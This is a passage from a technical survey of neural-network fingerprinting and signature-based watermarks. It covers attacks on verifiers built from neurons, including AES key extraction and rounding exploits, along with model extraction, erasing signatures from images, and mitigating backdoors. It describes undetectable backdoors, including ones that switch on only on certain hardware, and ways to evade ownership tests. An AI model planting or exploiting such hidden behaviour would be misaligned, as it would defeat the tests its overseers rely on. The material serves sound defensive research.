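Each copy consists of a base network and n small branches built with LoRA, which adapts a network by adding a few extra weights. The owner trains two versions of every branch. The clean version does only the normal task, while the marked version also responds to its own trigger pattern. A routing component learns to send each pattern to the right branch. For a customer with the string 1011, the owner installs the marked versions of branches one, three and four and the clean version of branch two. To trace a copy, the owner submits all n patterns and writes 1 for each pattern that produces its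 planted response and 0 for the others. This takes one test per bit rather than one per customer, and it doesn't require any customer's key.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,000 copies with different 10-bit strings for each of several models, and read every string correctly. A ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-100 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, ending at 78.28%, and gained 0.46% more parameters. The initial training took about half an hour, and each copy then took 4.43 milliseconds. Generating 100,000 copies took about an hour in total. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an earlier method, which retrains the network for every customer, would need 54 days.

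The routing has to keep the branches separate. When the researchers left out the training step that does this, removing any one mark made all the others unreadable. They also had to train the clean and marked versions of each branch to behave alike on ordinary inputs, because the classifier's accuracy fell to 68.62% without this step.

After further training on ordinary data, more than 99% of the bits in the marks were still correct. But a small error rate matters when the strings are short. The owner reserves the strings of all zeros and all ones, which leaves 1,022 usable 10-bit strings, and the 1,000 copies used nearly all of them. One misread bit therefore almost always gives another customer's string. If each bit is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the owner reads all ten correctly only about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested 28-bit strings, which allow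 more than 268 million combinations. An owner with a few thousand customers could then choose strings that differ in many places, so that one error would not implicate an innocent customer.

### Making combined copies useless

Some researchers try to stop collusion from working. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that existing marks for image generators may hold too few bits for a tracing code, and that such a code identifies colluders only after they have made a merged model. Its proposed method makes any merged model unusable.

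*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* has a similar defense. For each customer, the owner adds a random matrix Ψ to the base network's weights and subtracts it from the branches:

W = (W₀ + Ψ) + (ΔW − Ψ).

Here W₀ is the original base and ΔW is the contribution of the branches. The two changes cancel when the copy runs as delivered. If a customer removes the branches, Ψ stays in the base, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. If two customers exchange branches, the matrices no longer cancel because each customer's is different. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this reduced accuracy from 78.28% to 50%.

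The formula also shows how colluders could get around the defense, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Each customer first adds the base weights to each branch. Ψ cancels in every sum, just as it does when the model runs, and leaves the original base plus one branch. Two customers can then compare these sums and swap any that differ. The resulting model should work normally and carry any mixture of their bits.

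Colluders who do this can change only the bits where their copies differ, which is the case fingerprinting codes are designed for. But 28 bits are too few for Tardos's code. For two colluders among 1,000 customers and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the formula gives a length of 2² × ln(1,000/10⁻⁶), or about 83 bits, before multiplying by the constant factor.

Large language models may be able to hold more marks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to give unusual replies to 24,576 secret prompts without making it noticeably worse at its normal work. They argue that an owner needs many marks to identify colluders and to replace the marks that each test reveals.

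## Running a signature check inside a network: real-number inputs, rounding and cost

The guarantees described so far assume that a verifier inside a model accepts exactly the strings that its signature scheme accepts. Signature schemes operate on bits, but a neural network computes with real numbers. If an outsider sends 0.3 or −7 where the scheme expects a bit, the network still computes an answer, and the scheme's unforgeability does not guarantee a rejection.

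### How a secure scheme can become an insecure network

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their theorem for inputs of zeros and ones. They remarked that it extends easily to real numbers, for instance by letting the sign of each number stand for a bit. This works in a network of threshold gates because each gate outputs only 0 or 1, so the verifier receives bits whatever the sender submits.

The sign rule weakens non-replicability. It ignores the size of each number, so someone who has one backdoored input can make some of its numbers slightly larger or smaller and get a new input that passes, although they still can't sign a new message.

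Most current networks use ReLU neurons instead of threshold gates. A ReLU outputs max(x, 0), which changes continuously with x, so the output of a ReLU network also changes continuously with its input. Such a network cannot turn every real number into a bit, because its output must pass through the values in between as it goes from 0 to 1.

A toy verifier shows the danger. Suppose it should accept four pairs of bits only if the two bits differ in every pair. Two neurons can compare a pair:

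XOR(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Each comparison gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they match. Another neuron combines the four results as ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3), which is 1 only if all four are 1. This toy verifier is correct for every string of bits. But an outsider can send 4 and 0 as the first pair and zeros for the rest. The first comparison then gives 4 and the others give 0, so the last neuron outputs 4 − 3 = 1 and the verifier accepts an input that fails three of its four tests.

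### Finding a secret corner

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied what attackers can do to cryptography built from ReLUs. The uses they had in mind were like those in the previous sections, including checking that an input is authorized and embedding a secret backdoor. In a talk of the same title, Shamir called the 2022 treatment technically correct but said it "missed all the fun" by allowing only zeros and ones.

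The basic component is a corner function. The strings of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a corner function is 1 at one of them and 0 at all the others. A single neuron can compute it. For the corner 101, the formula is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

Suppose the corner is secret and an outsider can only query the function. If the outsider may send only bits, every wrong guess returns 0 and rules out just one corner, so the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 2ⁿ. With real numbers, n queries are enough. For each query, the outsider starts at the center of the cube, where every coordinate is 0.5, and adds n to a different coordinate. At the center, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − n/2 for every possible secret. Adding n raises the sum to 1 + n/2 if the secret bit is 1 and lowers it to 1 − 3n/2 if the bit is 0, so the output is positive only when the bit is 1.

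For a 128-bit password, this takes 128 queries, while guessing with bit inputs could take 2¹²⁸ queries. Even Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, would need about 2⁶⁴.

### Extracting an AES key

Gerault and colleagues then attacked a real cipher, AES-128, which encrypts 128 bits at a time with a 128-bit key. In an earlier version of the talk, Shamir said that attempts to train a network to compute AES had always failed because the network memorizes its examples without learning the rule. So the researchers built the network directly.

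AES repeatedly XORs the data with bits derived from the key, which takes two neurons per bit. It also passes each group of eight bits through a fixed table called the S-box. Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so a sum of 128 corner functions computes it. All eight output bits together take 1,024 neurons. Similar sums compute the cipher's other steps. The resulting network gives the same output as AES on every string of bits. Its weights contain the key, and the attacker can only query the network.

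The attack exploits the first step, in which AES XORs each input bit x with a key bit k. For real numbers, the two-neuron XOR computes |x − k|. The attacker sets x first to a small number ε and then to −ε. If k is 0, both give ε, so the network's final outputs are identical. If k is 1, they give 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the final outputs usually differ. The attacker repeats this for each key bit to recover the whole key.

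Limiting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 prevents the attacker from sending −ε, but another attack still works. Only one S-box input, 01010010, produces eight zeros. When all eight output bits are 0, a tiny change to the input has no effect on them, provided that each corner function is flat at zero around the other corners (a slightly higher threshold ensures this). When any output bit is 1, the change is likely to spread all the way to the final output. The attacker tries the 256 values of one input byte until the final output stays still. If this happens at 11001000, the corresponding key byte is

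11001000 ⊕ 01010010 = 10011010.

Gerault and colleagues recovered the AES-128 key in every test. In sample runs of the code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), the first attack compared 512 pairs of queries, and the attack on limited inputs compared 4,096, or 256 for each of the 16 bytes. The first attack still works, with minor changes, when smoother sigmoid neurons replace the ReLUs.

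The 256-bit version of AES uses only half of its key in the first step. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports recovering the full key for every size of AES in tests with 1,000 random keys. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, write that known attacks recovered only the first half. Their own attack needed about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries to recover the second. The two results may assume different kinds of access, since Kim's count of 128 queries per round suggests an attacker who can test each round of the cipher separately.

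### The repair

A network cannot turn every real number into a bit, but it can make the ambiguous numbers useless to an attacker. Gerault and colleagues first pass each input through a steep step:

STEP(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

This gives exactly 0 for anything up to 1/3 and exactly 1 for anything from 2/3 upward. Only numbers in between remain ambiguous. A second function detects them:

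RECT(x) = 3(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)).

Shamir's slides omit the factor of 3 in RECT, but without it the function reaches only 1/3 and the argument below fails.

| Input x | STEP(x) | RECT(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |

The mask is the sum of RECT over all the inputs. If any input is ambiguous, the mask is at least 1. The network clamps each of the cipher's output bits between 0 and 1, subtracts the mask and applies a ReLU, so an ambiguous input turns every output into 0. If all the inputs are exact bits, the mask is 0 and leaves the outputs unchanged.

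The proof for ciphers shows that real-valued queries reveal nothing more about the key than ordinary queries do. If any input is ambiguous, the attacker gets only zeros, which reveal nothing. If no input is ambiguous, STEP turns the inputs into a string of bits, and the result is the cipher's output for that string minus a mask that the attacker can calculate. The attacker could have learned the same thing by sending those bits directly.

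A signature verifier has no secret key to leak, so it needs a different guarantee. Shamir's guarantee is that anyone who finds a real-valued string the repaired verifier accepts can turn it into a valid signature by applying STEP. If the result were not a valid signature, the verifier would output 0.

This guarantee is a little weaker than strong unforgeability. Someone who has a valid signature can replace a 1 with a 7 or a 0 with a −3, and the repaired verifier will still accept it. This gives them a new real-valued input, but not a signature on a new message. Requiring inputs to be whole numbers in the normal range prevents this.

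The repair also makes the verifier intolerant of noise. The mask reaches 1 once the inputs' distances from their nearest bits add up to 1/3, counting only inputs between 0 and 1. For the 19,360 bits of a Dilithium2 signature, that is an average error of 0.000017 per bit, so an honest sender must deliver exact bits.

### When the computer rounds

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most real numbers only approximately. A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Kim and Lee showed that the repair fails for this reason by recovering the key of the repaired AES-128 network with 128 queries. They used an input value that the step fails to turn into a bit.

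The formulas above show how this can happen. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighboring numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. For x = 40, the computer rounds x − 1/3 (about 39.667) to 39.75 and x − 2/3 (about 39.333) to 39.25. The difference is 0.5 instead of 1/3, so STEP(40) comes out as 1.5. RECT(40), calculated from left to right, still comes out as 0, so the mask does not react. The 1.5 then enters the cipher, where the first XOR leaves it unchanged if the key bit is 0 and turns it into 0.5 if the key bit is 1.

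More precise formats have the same problem at larger numbers:

| Format | Where neighboring numbers are 0.25 apart |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 32 to 64 |
| float16 | 256 to 512 |
| float32 | about 2.1 million to 4.2 million |
| float64 | about 1.1 to 2.3 quadrillion |

Kim and Lee's attack worked in all four formats. They blocked it by clamping every finite input to the range from 0 to 1 before the step. The clamp does not change the cipher or the proof for exact arithmetic.

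The clamp has to avoid the same rounding error. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is correct in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it gives 2 instead of 1 for x = 302. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) never subtracts one large number from another, so its output stays between 0 and 1.

The clamp stops this particular attack, but Kim and Lee say it remains open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision. A proof would have to track the rounding through every layer, given the order in which the hardware actually adds the numbers.

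Researchers had already met this problem in programs that certify that no small change to an input can fool a network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate such certificates, and recommended either modeling the rounding correctly or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presented small groups of neurons that detect the number format or the order of addition and then switch on a backdoor. A network can therefore pass every test on one machine and behave differently on another. An owner has to consider this if a thief might run a stolen verifier on different hardware.

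### Which of the three uses are at risk

The main danger with a signature verifier is that it accepts a string that contains no signature. This is most serious for user authentication, where an outsider who finds such a string gets correct answers without paying.

In an ownership test, the suspect could use such strings to argue that strangers can also trigger the verifier. In a tracing test, a dishonest owner could look for strings that every customer's copy accepts and present them as evidence against one customer. The judge can prevent both by checking each signature with standard software before sending it to the model, and by allowing only exact bits as input.

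A keyed hash inside the model is at greater risk because it contains a secret key. If a model computes the HMAC labels of Ngo and colleagues with neurons, real-valued queries might reveal that key even to someone who never sees the model's file.

The AES attack does not apply directly to HMAC. AES XORs the key with data that the attacker chooses, whereas HMAC XORs it with fixed constants and mixes in the message later. The attacker would also see only a class label or some rearranged scores, not the full hash. These differences make an attack harder, but the usual security argument for HMAC does not cover real-valued messages. The repair would protect the key in exact arithmetic. Putting the label in the signed message avoids the problem altogether.

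### Ordinary code or neurons

All these attacks depend on a verifier made of neurons. A verifier that runs as ordinary code beside the classifier receives bytes, so an outsider cannot give it a bit with a value between 0 and 1. The owner can also use a standard signature library, without masks or clamps.

A verifier written in ordinary code has a disadvantage for watermarking and tracing, because a thief who copies only the weights and loads them into their own software leaves it behind without knowing it existed. A verifier made of neurons is part of the network, so copying the weights copies it too. Another reason to use neurons, according to Shamir, is that future chips may run neural networks much faster than other programs.

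A verifier made of neurons may also need neurons to extract the signature from the image. To read the lowest bit of a pixel value p between 0 and 255, the network has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones, which it can do by repeatedly folding the range in half. It computes |p − 128|, subtracts 64 and takes the absolute value again, then repeats this step with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Subtracting the final result from 1 gives the bit. Each fold takes two ReLUs. A pixel value of 200 gives 0 and 201 gives 1, but 200.5 gives 0.5, so the decoder is open to the same kind of attack as the verifier.

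Ordinary image preparation can cause such errors by accident. Software often divides pixel values by 255 before giving them to a network. In bfloat16, dividing 128 by 255 and rounding gives 0.50390625. Multiplying that by 255 gives about 128.5 instead of 128, so the lowest bit is lost. The decoder therefore needs the original whole numbers.

Jin, Ma and Lin (2025) describe TensorCrypt, a system that falls between the two approaches, in *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation*. It translates a cipher into the operations of TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning framework, using table lookups and bitwise operations on whole numbers instead of sums of ReLUs. They prove that the translated program goes through the same internal values as the original, so it reveals nothing more to an observer. Their AES implementation ran up to 4.09 times as fast as earlier versions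 for graphics processors.

Such a verifier could be part of the model's saved description and still compute with exact bits. But TensorCrypt does not yet support elliptic-curve or post-quantum cryptography, so it cannot verify Ed25519 or Dilithium signatures.

### How large the network would be

The published AES benchmarks suggest that cryptography made of neurons can be fast. The repair added 2.8% to the time for encrypting one block and 0.3% for 10,000 blocks. Decrypting 10,000 blocks took 11.1 milliseconds, and a run of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, took 539 milliseconds, so AES made up 2% of the combined time. That share varied widely between comparisons. In a second test, with 2,048 tokens of text (about 512 blocks), AES took 6.18 milliseconds and GPT-2 Large took 30.1, which put AES at about 17% of the total. With Llama 3.1 8B, which took 1.79 seconds,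 AES made up about 0.3%.

Checking a signature is a different job, and hashing could be a large part of it. Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, compiled small versions of Keccak into networks. Keccak is the basis of the SHA-3 hash functions, and ML-DSA uses it too. For a single block of data, their formulas are

depth = 6 × rounds + 2 and width = 275w,

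where w is 1/25 of the number of bits in Keccak's internal state. The full-size function has 24 rounds and w = 64, which gives 146 layers, the widest with 17,600 neurons. ResNet-18 has 18 layers.

Long messages need many more layers, because SHA3-256 processes 1,088 bits at a time and each block depends on the result of the previous one. By Domunco and colleagues' formula, a color image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 23 blocks and would need 3,360 layers, while one of 224 by 224 pixels takes 1,107 blocks and would need 161,624. Hashing the blocks in parallel and combining the results in a tree reduces the 161,624 layers to about 1,800, but the widest layer then has about 36 million neurons. Domunco and colleagues tested only small versions, and some of the constants depend on their compiler. Even so, a signature that covers the whole picture is much easier to check in ordinary code.

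Goldwasser and colleagues' constant-depth verifier avoids the long chain of layers by putting the intermediate results in the signature. For one block of full-size Keccak, the 1,600-bit states after each of the 24 rounds total 38,400 bits. These would fill about a quarter of the lowest bits in the larger image, so only three blocks would fit.

### Shallow lattice-based verifiers

The four-layer lattice verifier is a better fit for a neural network because its main step is a set of weighted sums. However, the proof covers only inputs made of bits. The first layer is meant to multiply every message bit by every signature bit, using threshold gates that output 1 when the two numbers add up to at least 2. This gives the correct product for bits, but generally not for other real numbers.

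Suppose an outsider sends 1 and 2 as two message bits, and 1 and 0 as two signature bits. The sums are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the gates output 1, 0, 1 and 1. No actual bits give these products, because three products of 1 require all four bits to be 1, which would make the fourth product 1 as well. The later layers therefore receive values that the security argument does not cover. This doesn't prove that a forgery is possible. An extra layer of threshold gates can close the gap by first turning every input into a bit, which makes five layers instead of four.

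Rounding also matters in this verifier, because its second layer adds up many products and needs the remainder after division by q. The float32 format represents every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, and bfloat16 only up to 256. If the sums exceed the format's limit, the remainder may be wrong. Even approximate solutions are hard to forge, so the verifier can accept them and tolerate small errors, but errors close to the size of q would make its decision meaningless.

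### Running time and the choice of signature

Decoding the Dilithium2 signature was the slow step in Ngo and colleagues' attack, taking up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The decoder only reads the lowest bits of a 93-by-93-pixel square, about 26,000 bits in total, which is very little work compared with ResNet-18's roughly 1.8 billion multiplications. The delay probably comes from inefficient decoding code.

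Ngo and colleagues did not report running times for the three protective uses. In the watermark experiment, signatures arrive separately from the images, so the model has nothing to decode. If the owner hides signatures in the images instead, the model has to check every customer's image for one, not only the 100 triggers. A slow decoder would then delay every response, and a thief might notice.

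Ed25519 has shorter signatures, but Dilithium2 is resistant to quantum computers and its numbers are better suited to a network. Ed25519 uses numbers of about 255 bits, which a network would have to split into many pieces. Dilithium2 uses whole numbers below 8,380,417, each of which fits exactly in float32, although the product of two of them may not.

For authentication on a server, the owner can start with Ed25519 and change schemes later, because the owner controls the software. A copy on a customer's device may keep its original verifier for years, so a post-quantum scheme is safer there. An ownership claim that uses Ed25519 could still hold after quantum computers become able to forge its signatures, if the owner had registered the signed triggers before then. New signatures made during a dispute would no longer prove ownership, because anyone with the verification key and such a computer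 could make them too.

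## Copying the model or cleaning its inputs without breaking the signature

An adversary can defeat a signature-based mark without forging a signature or exploiting the verifier's arithmetic, either by training a new model on the marked model's answers or by altering images before the model receives them. For some tasks, they can also work out clean answers from a marked model without knowing whether it contains a mark. These attacks require only black-box access, which the proofs already allow.

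### An imitation carries no mark

To imitate a classifier, a thief collects images, sends them to the model and trains a new network to give the same answers. None of the images contains a valid signature, so the model answers exactly as it would without a verifier, and the new network cannot learn anything about the mark. If the owner tests a ten-class imitation with 100 signed triggers, the imitation will match about ten of them by chance, far below the threshold of 65.

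This follows from the guarantee by Goldwasser and colleagues that hides the mark. Nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the marked and clean models differ. An owner who wants the mark to survive copying must give up this guarantee and let the mark affect some ordinary answers.

A thief who has stolen the model file can use the same method. They run the stolen model on their own images, train a new network on its answers and delete the original. The new network lacks the verifier, even if the thief never knew the original had one, so the persistence proof of Ngo and colleagues does not apply. A customer who wants to leak a copy can remove the tracking labels in the same way. The method requires images and computing power, and the new network is usually somewhat less accurate.

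### Query limits and paying customers

Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark does not protect against extraction. They suggest limiting queries or authenticating users, but neither measure reliably prevents extraction.

Pei and colleagues used 50,000 queries to imitate an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. If a service allowed 10,000 queries a day, one customer could make all 50,000 in five days. A much lower limit would also affect honest customers with many images to classify, and a thief could get around it by opening several accounts.

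Authentication can keep outsiders from collecting answers if the service sends them an error. If it sends altered scores instead, they can undo the alteration. But a paying customer receives the classifier's real scores, which are more useful for training an imitation than class labels alone because they also show which wrong classes scored high. The signature identifies the customer but does not show what they do with the answers.

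Authentication still helps the owner enforce limits on each customer and record who asked what. If a rival model appears, the record may show that one customer sent 50,000 varied images in a week. That would be grounds for suspicion but would not prove that the rival trained on the answers.

### Recovering the exact weights

An imitation only has to behave like the original. Some researchers have the more ambitious goal of calculating the original's weights from its answers. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can agree with a classifier on a test set without having its weights, and that accurate information about many weights may not be enough to build a useful classifier.

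The usual attack looks for bends in the output of a ReLU network. Each neuron is either on or off, and the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches. Take a neuron that contributes

5 · ReLU(3x − 2y − 1)

to the output. It switches at the point x = 1, y = 1. If the attacker moves through that point in the x direction, the slope of the output changes by 15. In the y direction it changes by 10, so the two weights have sizes in the ratio 3 to 2. If the attacker increases x and y together, the slope changes by 5 and not by 25, so the weights have opposite signs.

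The attacker still doesn't know whether the weights are proportional to 3 and −2 or to −3 and 2. Other neurons add their own slopes on both sides of the bend, which hides the side where this neuron is active. The attacker finds each neuron's sign in a separate step, then uses the recovered layer to attack the next one.

By 2020, researchers could recover a network with 100,000 weights from about 3 million queries, but the time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presented a much faster way to find the signs and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers. The test assumed that the attacker already knew the sizes of the weights, which nobody could then recover beyond about the third layer.

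Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found two reasons for this. In deeper layers, so few neurons may be on at once that the attacker has too few independent equations to solve for the weights. The attacker can also mistake a bend from a later layer for one in the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, they attacked three networks with eight hidden layers each, using only queries:

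| Training data | Neurons per hidden layer | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | about 930 million | All layers, with 99.90% of the weights that affect the output |
| MNIST | 8 | about 300 million | All layers, with 99.68% of the weights that affect the output |
| MNIST | 16 | not completed | Stopped at the seventh layer |

The missing weights affect more of the input space than one would expect from the percentages. In both completed attacks, about a quarter of the input space depended on at least one weight that the attack had not recovered. On the rest, the copies had relative errors of at most 0.036%. Liu and colleagues also attacked each layer of the wider MNIST network separately, assuming perfect knowledge of the layers before it, and recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every layer beyond the third.

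These networks are tiny compared with ResNet-18. The attacker also has to know the architecture, send any real numbers as inputs, and receive unrounded outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. An ordinary image service accepts only whole pixel values from 0 to 255, so the attacker can't change inputs by the tiny steps needed to measure a bend. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that such attacks do not apply to its larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Several stages of the experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation* also relied on extra help, including access to gradients and to the true weights of earlier layers.

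Some of the other restrictions have weakened. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to smooth neurons such as GELU, SiLU and sigmoid. These have no sharp bends, but they behave almost linearly outside a narrow region, so the attacker can compare the linear parts on either side. For several types, this made part of the attack easier than with ReLUs. The attacker can also work out which type a network uses, so keeping it secret does not help. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with services that return only a class label.

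Even a perfect attack of this kind would fail to copy a signature mark. As long as the verifier rejects every query, its last neuron stays at zero, so bends inside the verifier never affect the output. The attacker would recover the classifier's weights but not the verifier's.

A query limit works much better against this attack than against imitation. At 10,000 queries a day, the smaller of the two completed attacks would take about 80 years.

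### Distillation of large models

Companies that copy large language models train one model on the answers of a stronger one, a form of imitation they call distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Recovering such a model exactly is much harder. In 2023, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* listed transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and text inputs among the open problems. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount and measure how fast the output changes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks one component found in many language models,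 but only in isolation. Distillation avoids these difficulties because it needs only questions and the model's answers.

### Cleaning the images

A thief who leaves the model and its verifier unchanged can still block the owner's test by altering images before they reach the model. Many services resize and compress every image for ordinary reasons, which also scrambles any signature hidden in the lowest bits.

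Small changes to the input are enough to break a hidden signature. If the service changes one pixel value in a hundred by 1, a 512-bit Ed25519 signature survives with probability 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. For a 19,360-bit Dilithium2 signature, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁵. A thief who suspects a hidden signature can erase it by setting every lowest bit to 0. This changes no pixel value by more than 1, so it should hardly affect the classifier's accuracy.

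Cleaning the image can still break the signature when the two are sent separately, as in Ngo and colleagues' watermark experiment. The signed message in that experiment is the exact bytes of the trigger image, so if the service changes one pixel before the verifier receives the image, the signature no longer matches.

### The smoothing defense

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a more general way of cleaning inputs to defend a client who has received an untrusted model. The client adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy version and averages the answers. A backdoored input is close to the original, so their noisy versions overlap and the averages should be similar.

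Let h be the supplied model, which returns a number between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

s(x) = average of h(x + t),

where t adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d input numbers. They prove that for any two inputs x and x′,

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e is about 2.718 and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. This holds for every model h, however maliciously somebody designed it.

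The smoothed model is also useful if the correct answer changes slowly as the input changes. Suppose the answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region. Then the average error of s exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d. The client can't be sure these assumptions hold, but can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on test data.

More noise therefore gives more protection but less accuracy, and the right amount depends on how far the backdoor moves an input. Storing a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits changes at most 512 numbers by 1 each, which moves the input a distance of at most √512, or about 22.6. Under the formula, σ must be about 174 to guarantee that the smoothed output changes by no more than 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 255, that much noise would make most pictures unrecognizable.

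The formula has to cover every possible backdoor that moves an input this far, including those designed to resist noise. A signature in the lowest bits fails with much less noise, because a standard deviation of 1 is enough to make each of those bits nearly random. The thief also needs only one noisy version of each image, while someone who wants the theorem's guarantee has to average over many. Estimating s to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model by the paper's bound.

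### The error-correcting reply

A backdoor's designer can respond by making it less fragile. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would let the signature construction withstand noise, as long as the noise is much smaller than the change made by the backdoor. Such a code stores information redundantly, so that it can be recovered after some of it is damaged. They do not work out the details, but repeating the information several times is a simple example of such a code.

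An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 lowest bits. An owner could store each bit of a 512-bit Ed25519 signature 200 times and still have about 48,000 left for the message. The decoder takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit before passing the signature to the verifier. Even if noise flips 30% of the stored bits at random, the chance of getting any signature bit wrong is less than one in 50,000.

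Repetition does not help if the thief sets all the lowest bits to 0, because that erases every copy. The owner then has to make larger changes to the pixels. An attacker who wants an image to look normal can't change it much, but the owner's trigger images can look like anything. The owner could divide the image into 784 squares of 8 by 8 pixels and make each one black or white, as in a QR code. That leaves room for a signature and a 272-bit message. The pattern should survive moderate noise, compression and resizing, though a suspect could refuse to process images that look so odd.

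The signed message must be the decoded 272 bits, not the exact pixels, so anyone with one working trigger can make another by changing some of its pixels. This weakens non-replicability but matters little in an ownership test, because a new label still requires a new signature. The owner must also build the decoder into the model before anyone steals it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

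Smoothing can fail because it queries the model only near the original input. A backdoor may give the same false answer throughout that region, and one built with an error-correcting code does roughly this around every signed input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proposed querying the model at random points far from the input and calculating the answer from its outputs there. They developed the method to protect clients from hostile backdoors without first detecting them.

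Suppose the correct answer to x is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model return 100 whenever x is close to 5. A user who wants the answer for 5 asks about two random points instead, say 1 and 8, and receives 3 and 17. The straight line through these two points gives the correct answer, 11, at x = 5. Some random points may also trigger the backdoor, so the user repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

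Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly, as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate enough for the task. Their procedure, a mitigator, can query the supplied model and may also use honest labelled examples. It has to satisfy two conditions, except with negligible probability:

- The result is accurate, with an error below some stated limit.
- The result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the user supplied. More exactly, it is close to a sample from a fixed "canonical" distribution of clean models, which depends on the task but not on the supplied model.

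A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and returns only a clean answer to it, which can require much less work. Either must take less work than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard the supplied model and train their own.

The user can test the supplied model's accuracy on random examples. But they have to assume that the true labels follow a suitable pattern, and the proofs cover only a few such patterns.

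### When global removal works

The global method applies when each input is a list of n values, all 1 or −1, and every such list is equally likely. Any function of these inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values, such as x₁x₄x₇. A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size. The method assumes that the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function, and works as follows:

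1. The supplied model and the τ-heavy function both have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², so their weights differ by at most τ/3 on any parity.
2. Parities that matter in the τ-heavy function therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the supplied model, and all others have at most τ/3.
3. A search procedure called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the supplied model and lists the parities with large weights. Because of the gap between τ/3 and 2τ/3, a backdoor cannot change this list.
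4. The user ignores the supplied model's weights and estimates new ones from honest labelled examples.

The user takes only the list from the supplied model, and the list depends only on the task. The new model therefore has no backdoor, even if the supplied model was mathematically impossible to tell from a clean one.

This covers decision trees that ask at most log₂ n yes-or-no questions. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method can learn all such functions from random examples alone, so a supplied model is useful. For n = 1,024, the trees have a depth of up to 10 and τ is 2/1,024. Under the theorem for yes-or-no labels, the supplied model can then make at most one error in about 38 million inputs.

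### When local removal works

The local method extends the straight-line example to n inputs. It assumes that the correct answer is close to a linear function and that the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded region without dents or holes. In the procedure from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the user picks two random points on a line through the input of interest so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that affects few inputs will therefore rarely affect either point. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n.

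Its weakness is that small errors grow. The random points are usually far from the input, so extending the line multiplies any error in the model's answers at those points. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the supplied model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A model that estimates house prices from ten numbers must therefore be within $50 on most inputs to guarantee a clean answer within $10,000. With the 150,528 numbers in a resized ImageNet picture, the error could grow by a factor of about 3 million.

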